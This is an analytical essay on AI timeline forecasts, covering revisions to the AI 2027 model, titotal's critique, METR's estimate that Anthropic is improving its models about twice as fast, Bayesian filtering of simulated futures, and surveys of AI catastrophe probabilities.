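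*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed direction that April and moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5, because METR had released a new version of its tests and recent models had kept to the faster trend. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him. He lowered the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete, at an 80% success rate, from three years of a person's work to one.

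These two changes shorten a simple extrapolation by about two years. The longest 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours, and a working year has about 2,000 hours. AI needed about 12 more doublings on Kokotajlo's old assumptions, which would take five and a half years, and just over 10 on his new ones, which would take three and a half. His medians are earlier than both estimates, mainly because he expects the doublings to speed up.

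In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that they prefer. It uses "uplift", the number of times faster that engineers at AI companies write code when they have AI's help. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

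5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. If uplift was only 1.2, the top of the range that METR had measured, the date would be about a year later. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the study. If uplift was 4, as Anthropic's employees had reported on average, the date would be autumn 2027.

| Author | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
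|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and the companies' revenue all gave similar dates, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland chose a later date than the model's, partly because a later date had proved more accurate before. The 2025 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while he said 2030, which he now thinks was the better forecast.

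The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, it was unclear whether the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Kokotajlo's "November 2027" is therefore a conditional forecast, and anyone who expects new regulation has reason to give a later date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The update moved that milestone to 2027 in November.

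### titotal's critique of the 2025 model

The most thorough criticism of the model behind *AI 2027* came from titotal, the physicist who later found the error in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel report. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the "superexponential" curve, to which the authors gave about a 40% chance. On that curve, AI's time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is

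4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, regardless of where it starts. As titotal points out, even if it started at a nanosecond and the target were a trillion years, AI would reach the target before the end of 2029. AI 2027 also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

Another complaint was that the write-up described the authors' preferred method misleadingly. It said they fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fit had "informed" those dates. A graph the authors shared widely also didn't come from the model.

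To show how little could be concluded from METR's 11 data points, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them. Depending on the curve and the definition used, a superhuman coder would arrive sometime from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, thanked titotal and paid a $500 reward for finding mistakes. He agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and dropped one of the arguments for the superexponential curve. But he defended using judgement where there were no data, and called the model the "least bad" available. His main argument for faster doublings was that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. In an updated version of the model, superhuman coders still had a 25 to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Without the superexponential curve, he said, the chance would be much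 lower but still above 10%.

Other readers were divided. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* valued the substance of the critique but argued that titotal sometimes expected models to match past data too closely. *The practical value of flawed models* defended using imperfect models, although its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code.

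The critic titotal was mostly right about the model's quality. Its output mainly reflected the authors' judgement, and readers who treated the graphs as measurements trusted the forecast too much. Lifland first said the critique wouldn't change his median significantly. He later edited this to say it plausibly would, and in July he delayed his median date for AGI by two years, partly because of corrections to the model.

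But a weak model can still give a reasonable forecast. The longest 80% horizon took about 14 months to rise from 15 minutes in early 2025 to 3.1 hours in May 2026. The superexponential curve also gives 14 months, before allowing for any help from AI research, while steady doublings every 4.5 months give 16. Steady doublings every four months would fit as well as the superexponential curve, so the new data don't show which kind of curve is right. They do count against the fastest of titotal's six curves, on which AI would have handled tasks of six weeks or more by mid-2026.

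### Grading the story against reality

A detailed story contains many predictions that people can check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates how fast reality was moving compared with the story. On its scale, 1 means a quantity is changing at the story's pace, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, an AI company in the story reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the start. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after the start, so by a simple count its valuation grew at a third of the story's pace.

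In February 2026 the authors estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, were well behind, with a best score of 74.5% by mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the authors' faulty graph, which had made the forecast look worse than it was.

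They raised the overall figure to about 75% in July and to a range of 70 to 90% in August. Faster progress was probably not the only reason, because for the August estimate they removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where actual progress had fallen far behind. The figure also depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

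The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up research at AI companies. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one author explained that nobody can observe this speedup directly, and that the score was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of the story. The speedup could have grown at close to the predicted pace since then, even though it was far below the predicted level.

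A single percentage also leaves out predictions that aren't about pace. "AI 2027" titled its early 2026 chapter "Coding Automation", which its authors reasonably count as a success. In the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, but AI Futures Project found no sign that this had happened.

If the pace stays constant, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%, according to the authors. These dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone after about 20 months, so the full range of 70 to 90% would put it between about February and September 2027. But the pace may not stay constant. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate for the start of the rapid phase from late 2027 to mid-2028.

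A pace of 75% is close to what Kokotajlo expected when he published the story. In the story, something like AGI arrives in September 2027, 29 months after the story begins. At 75% of that pace, it would take about 39 months, which almost exactly matches his median of 2028. Lifland's median of 2031 implied a pace of only about 40%, so progress has so far been much faster than he expected.

### One story or a wide range of dates?

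The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that most people should have what he calls "broad timelines". Informed experts still disagree by decades, and he sees no good reason for an outsider to be confident that one camp is right. Many individual forecasters are unsure as well. In early 2026 there was an 80% chance, on Kokotajlo's own distribution, that AGI would arrive between 2027 and some time after 2050. Ord divided that distribution into American presidential terms:

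| Presidential term | Chance that AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| The current one, to January 2029 | 28% |
| The next one | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% |

Kokotajlo's median was then about four years away. Ord expects most people to hear "four years" as "between three and five", which leaves out most of the possibilities in Kokotajlo's forecast. He also worries that if 2027 passes without incident, many people who know only the title of *AI 2027* will conclude that its authors were wrong, and may stop listening to other warnings about AI.

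A story has some advantages over a probability distribution. It shows how one event could lead to another, which helps a government notice steps it has no plan for. AI 2027 compares its scenario to military exercises about a war over Taiwan, which are useful even if no war follows. A story also gives critics specific claims to check, and Kokotajlo used the grading to adjust his own forecast. Far more people will read a story than will study a probability curve. One reader of Ord's essay said that most of his friends would need an hour to understand a distribution.

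The story and the probability distribution serve different purposes, so the authors were right to publish both. But they should not have put a year in the title without a probability beside it. A subtitle saying that superhuman coders had roughly a one-in-three chance of arriving by the end of 2027 would have matched their updated model and been hard for a newspaper to misread. Some readers thought the story should have been set in 2029 or 2030. That would have been closer to the authors' medians, but it wouldn't have stopped people from treating one possible year as a firm prediction.

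Ord argues that long projects are still worthwhile. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Others accept a wide range of possible arrival dates but still favour work that produces results quickly, because scenarios in which AI arrives early are more dangerous and fewer people have prepared for them.

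Ord's calculation depends on his own distribution, which has a median of 2038. By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030 if nobody slowed AI down. That milestone comes before the transformation Ord has in mind, but someone who shares Kokotajlo's view should expect a book begun in August 2026 to appear in a very different world. Lifland's 90% date was four decades later, so the same book would seem much more worthwhile to him.

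## How one report moved forecasts in November 2026

In August 2026 Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was about 2030. On 10 November he said it was 2027. The biggest reason was a report METR published five days earlier, which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR called its own estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic had removed most of the supporting evidence from the published version, so people disagreed about how much it should change a forecast.

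### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR investigated whether progress at Anthropic had sped up, and how much of any speed-up AI had caused. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on records and interviews.

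The main measure of progress was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on Epoch's index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If horizons had been doubling every eight months, scores rising 1.9 times as fast would shorten the doubling time to about four months.

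The result depends partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated such models from the day most employees could use them. The newer models make it harder to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, as someone could from the released models alone. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for its Haiku 5.5 model.

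METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. These gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the leading companies, which would raise Anthropic's own rate without any change at the frontier.

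METR's final judgement also drew on the interviews and evidence that Anthropic removed. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This matters because forecastingaifutures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had suggested that Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case progress could slow again.

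Other causes are harder to exclude. METR thought these causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, but they left open how much of the gain came from AI. Anthropic's staff also disagreed on the share, so the 80% is an informed guess.

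The staff's estimates of their own productivity were much higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and had cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Even if the staff's answers were accurate, research as a whole might speed up by much less, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

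### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions include intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much algorithms had improved, and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

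Readers can't examine most of METR's data, so they can only judge the report by asking how likely METR would have been to say "about twice" if the true figure were, for example, 1.3. Some facts make such an overstatement less likely. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and people are usually more careful before announcing a result that contradicts their expectations. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work.

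There are also reasons for more caution. METR needs the companies' permission to do this kind of research, and it acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions especially frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the 2021 debate that led to the Olympiad bet, agreed that the public urgently needs more and better evidence.

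The benchmark index could also overstate or understate progress. It favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. But METR found signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's text. Model 2 may be an example, as it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi suspects that this score is too low because Anthropic built the model for internal research and gave it fewer general skills.

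The investigation also showed how much a yes-or-no claim can leave out. Brinsa quotes the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, which called the speed-up from AI significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public claim was true of that number, but it would also have been true of 1.2. In the private version, Anthropic said that its central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration.

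### From 2 to 1.7

The AI Futures Project's model needs the part of the speed-up that AI caused. If AI is responsible for a given share of the increase, then

AI-caused speed-up = 1 + share × (total speed-up − 1)

With METR's 1.9 and 80%, this gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which rounds to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. Other figures that METR considered reasonable give very different results.

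| Total speed-up | If AI caused half of the increase | If AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 times | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. METR's central figure is well above that range, but METR said it would not be surprised by some figures within it.

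A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress is also much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. By that estimate, the 1.7 is roughly what one would expect if the staff's twelvefold answers were close to the truth. In April, he had written in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely. This does not confirm the staff's answers, since METR had good reasons to distrust the polls, but the 1.7 and twelvefold figures are less contradictory than they look.

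### Keeping the futures that match

In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. To update the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. The median arrival date for SAR in those futures was February 2027, three months after they published.

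Filtering is a simple form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weight of each simulated future by the probability of seeing the new evidence in that future. Filtering sets that probability to 1 if the future matches the evidence and 0 if it doesn't. This is correct if the measurement is exact, but if the measurement is noisy, it discards futures in which METR overestimated the speed-up.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model produces 1,000 futures, and in 40 of them AI causes a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The fourth column gives the chance that an investigation like METR's would report 1.7 in each kind of future, and the last two columns apply those chances.

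| True speed-up | Futures | With SAR by the end of 2027 | Chance of a reading of 1.7 | Futures left after weighting | With SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 500 | 20 | 5% | 25 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 300 | 45 | 20% | 60 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 160 | 60 | 40% | 64 | 24 |
| 1.7 | 40 | 32 | 50% | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 157 | | 169 | 50 |

Before the report, the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is 157 in 1,000, or about 16%. Someone who takes the reading as exact keeps only the 40 futures in the fourth row. SAR arrives in 32 of them, so the forecast rises to 80%. Someone who allows for error keeps some futures from every row, 169 in total. SAR arrives in 50 of those, so the forecast rises to about 30%.

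The second answer is much lower because slower futures were far more common to begin with. A reading of 1.7 is more likely if the true speed-up is 1.7 than if it is 1.3, but there are 300 futures with a speed-up of 1.3 and only 40 with a speed-up of 1.7. The average speed-up in the weighted futures is about 1.4. A forecaster who trusts this model should therefore believe that METR's figure is probably too high, even if METR's method is unbiased.

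The right size for the correction depends on the noise. The 5%, 20%, 40% and 50% in the example are invented, but METR's own range suggests the noise is considerable. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, METR's "1.3 to 3 times" becomes 1.24 to 2.6 times.

Lifland and colleagues also tried adding a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May, which moved the dates later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that the excess over one grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. Most simulated futures that reached 1.7 by November had got there even faster, so they were on course for an earlier SAR. Adding one more piece of rough information about the past can change the result noticeably, which is a reason not to take the month of February too seriously.

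### The dates from each method

Besides the filtered model, the group used simpler methods, several of which extend a recent trend until it reaches the level that SAR would require.

| Method | When SAR arrives | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7 in November | February 2027 | Treats the estimate as exact |
| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | Assumes no further acceleration |
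| Extending the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 | Assumes no further acceleration |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Self-reports may be too high |

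"Research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The method based on it gives September or July, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Three of the methods leave out the extra speed that AI would add to AI research after November, so there is some reason to think their dates are too late.

The methods share much of their evidence, so the closeness of their dates is less reassuring than it looks. Most depend in some way on Anthropic's account of its own progress, including its benchmark scores, its staff's answers, and a graph of automation that it produced partly by having its models rate the work. If Anthropic's data exaggerate the trend, most of these dates are too early. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd also extended the automation graph and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027, but he used the same data.

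After considering all this, every author thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, and it is close to what they called AGI in their earlier forecasts. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

In August, Lifland gave an automated coder, which should come before SAR, a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. He therefore probably gave SAR less than a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Going from 20% to anything above 50% requires a likelihood ratio of more than 4. In the invented example, the ratio is about 2.3 if we allow for noise and about 21 if we ignore it. Lifland's update could be reasonable, particularly since he had other new evidence besides METR's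 report, but it is rather large for one uncertain measurement.

### The title and the forecast

"Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" gives a probability and a condition about a slowdown in the post itself, but the title omits both. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on at increasing speed.

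An author at the bottom of the 35 to 65% range thinks AI probably won't be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027. "Likely" has no number attached, and on the American intelligence agencies' scale it can mean anything from 55 to 80%. Suppose a reader takes it as 65% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would push SAR beyond 2027. Her probability should then be 0.8 × 0.65, or 52%. If she uses the middle of the range for TED-AI instead of 65%, the same calculation gives 40%.

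A slowdown is a serious possibility. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Dario Amodei had called for one in September, and the authors argued in their post for a pause across the whole industry. If governments or companies take that advice and 2027 ends without SAR, someone who remembers only the title will think the forecast failed, but it won't have, because its condition won't have been met.

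The group had already seen newspapers misread the title of *AI 2027*. It wrote the November post in a hurry because it thought the news was urgent. The hurry explains the post's title, but including the word "probably" would have taken no longer.

### What a 4% surprise says about the model

A group that made 20 independent forecasts, each giving an event a 4% chance, would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one of those events happen, even if all its probabilities were right. Still, Kokotajlo's August version was the most aggressive of the group's models, and its forecast covered less than three months. The AI Futures Project said then that improvements in its model and evidence made it feel "somewhat more confident", and the surprise suggests that this added confidence was premature.

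How strongly a reading of 1.7 counts against Kokotajlo's model again depends on the noise. If METR had established beyond doubt that the speed-up was exactly 1.7, a rival model that had been certain of at least 1.7 would gain on Kokotajlo's by 25 to 1 or more. But the 4% was the probability for the true speed-up, not for METR's reading. In the invented example, the true speed-up is 1.7 in only 4% of futures, but METR would report 1.7 in 17% of them. A rival that considers the same four speeds could give that reading at most a 50% chance, so the reading could favour it by at most 50% to 17%, or about 3 to 1.

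The model and METR may also be measuring slightly different things. The model estimates how much AI speeds up progress compared with the past. METR's number is based on one company's benchmark scores, and the period used for comparison may have been slow for that company. If the right total is the 1.4 that METR got with all developers' models, the AI-caused part is about 1.3, and the gap between that and the August model may be small.

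A more awkward problem with filtering is that when a model fails, its few simulated futures that match the evidence may match it for the wrong reasons. In the median surviving future, AI systems already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That fits poorly with METR's finding that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. If progress sped up for a reason the model doesn't include, the dates in the surviving futures are unreliable, however well those futures match the 1.7.

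Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and considered changes to the model's inputs and structure, but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find the fault, it makes sense to give the filtered result less weight than the simpler methods. They seem to have done something like this, since their final forecast is for 2027 as a whole.

The report also reversed one of the group's earlier findings. When the group graded *AI 2027* in February, the lowest score was for how much AI speeds up research at AI companies. By November the group thought reality was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, though a different estimation method could explain some of the reversal.

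### People who had already updated, or didn't

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought the new forecasts moved in the right direction but went a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people had started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility.

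His forecast is therefore close to the authors', although their titles and public statements make the disagreement look bigger. Someone at 45% and someone at 60% would make nearly the same plans, and if SAR arrives in 2027, the result will favour the 60% forecast by only 1.3 to 1.

Mowshowitz also complained that others had changed their forecasts too late. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5, and people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was getting faster. He asked what others had expected METR to find. A forecaster who was fairly sure that METR would confirm Anthropic's claims should have made most of the change before 5 November. Mowshowitz says he had done so, and that the report changed his views only slightly.

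The complaint is partly right. METR's benchmark figure was only a little above the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, so it should have surprised few people who had read the card. (That 1.7 is the total speed-up, and it matches the AI Futures Project's figure for the part that AI caused only by coincidence.) But a company preparing to sell shares to the public has reasons to describe its progress generously, so it was reasonable to discount such claims until an outsider had looked at the data. METR's estimate of AI's share of the speed-up was new. Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, also said after the report that he expected very rapid progress soon.

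### OpenAI's own tasks

The best opposing evidence came from OpenAI. In September it published data on how often its AI systems succeeded at real internal research tasks of different lengths, and in November it added more detail, a new method and several more months of data. Naam found that the 80% horizon on these tasks had grown far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

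The horizon was also short. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, which put the 80% success horizon at about 16 minutes. Google's was about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

The gap in length matters less than it seems. METR times people who are generally skilled but may not know the particular software, and an expert can be up to ten times faster, so some difference was predictable. A factor of 33 is also only about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. The slow growth matters more, because if real horizons are doubling much more slowly than that, the gap will keep widening.

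OpenAI's data don't contradict METR's main finding. METR studied a different company, and it measured progress on well-specified tasks while warning that the link between that progress and messier work was uncertain. METR also thought AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. An assistant that can work unsupervised for only 16 minutes may still save a researcher a lot of time if she checks its work. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks as they come to trust it, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the systems improve.

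OpenAI's data are a stronger argument against the step from METR's finding to SAR. A company could rely on AI researchers alone only if they could do long, ill-defined work without help, and OpenAI found slow growth in their ability to do that kind of work. Someone who had raised her forecast from 16% to 30% after METR's report might think slow growth in real horizons is half as likely if SAR is coming by the end of 2027 as it is otherwise. Her forecast would then fall to about 18%. Naam would probably use a lower ratio and Kokotajlo a higher one, but both would have to treat the two sets of data as evidence about the same question.

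### After the revision

The AI Futures Project does not appear to have changed its dates again by early December. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that in mid-November OpenAI put its newest Astra model in the "High" category for AI self-improvement. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed. If that analysis restores some of what Anthropic removed from METR's report, other people will be able to estimate the noise themselves.

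The filtered model can be tested early because it gives SAR a 50% chance of arriving by about the end of February 2027. If SAR hasn't arrived by then, the result will favour, by 1.9 to 1, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance. If it has, the result will favour the filtered model by 10 to 1. Outsiders may not find out straight away, though. Anthropic's employees were using Models 2, 3 and 4 while the public had no access to them, and the company could also start relying on an AI researcher that the public can't use.

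## Probabilities of an AI catastrophe and their critics

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are harder to check than forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, because they may take until 2100 to settle and nobody could score them if AI killed everyone. Some people who make these forecasts have little confidence in the method. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who helped develop modern AI, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

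### What the estimates refer to

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

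AI Impacts' latest survey, from December 2024, produced a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio. The question had no deadline and covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel considered a third event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek article based on a Bloomberg column, gives the panel's medians for three dates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set a much lower bar, counting outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as "catastrophic". It surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025.

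| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Death of at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | Death of at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
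| 272 experts, late 2025 | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

Probabilities can differ widely just because their deadlines differ. If the yearly risk were constant and added up to 0.3% by the end of 2030, it would reach about 1.6% by 2050 and 4.7% by 2100. These figures are close to the 2% and 5% that the panel's experts gave. One newspaper could therefore report 0.3% and another 5%, even though the experts' forecasts were consistent.

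Some estimates are also conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought such measures were 50% likely and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%.

Most people who give an estimate don't state this condition. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with an asteroid, whose chance of hitting the Earth anyone can calculate by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable just to have a product that works. Someone who gives a 1% risk may therefore think that AI is fairly safe, or may think that it is very dangerous but expect governments to ban the most dangerous kinds, in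 which case the low estimate is not a reason to oppose a ban.

The best evidence on how definitions affect these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which the same 22 people answered several questions. By the end, the median "sceptic" gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median "concerned" participant gave 20%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included very low well-being and major falls in population as well as extinction, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

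Different definitions explain much of the difference between headline figures, but people also disagree widely when they answer the same question. In 2022, the AI experts' median probability was eight times the superforecasters' for the same event and date. The middle half of AI Impacts' respondents gave answers from 1% to 25%.

### No comparable past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify restrictions on AI, though not to academics or companies making the forecasts. They argue that people burdened by a restriction are owed a reason for it. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases or by deriving it from a theory. Otherwise she has to ask people to trust her judgement, and they need some evidence that it is good.

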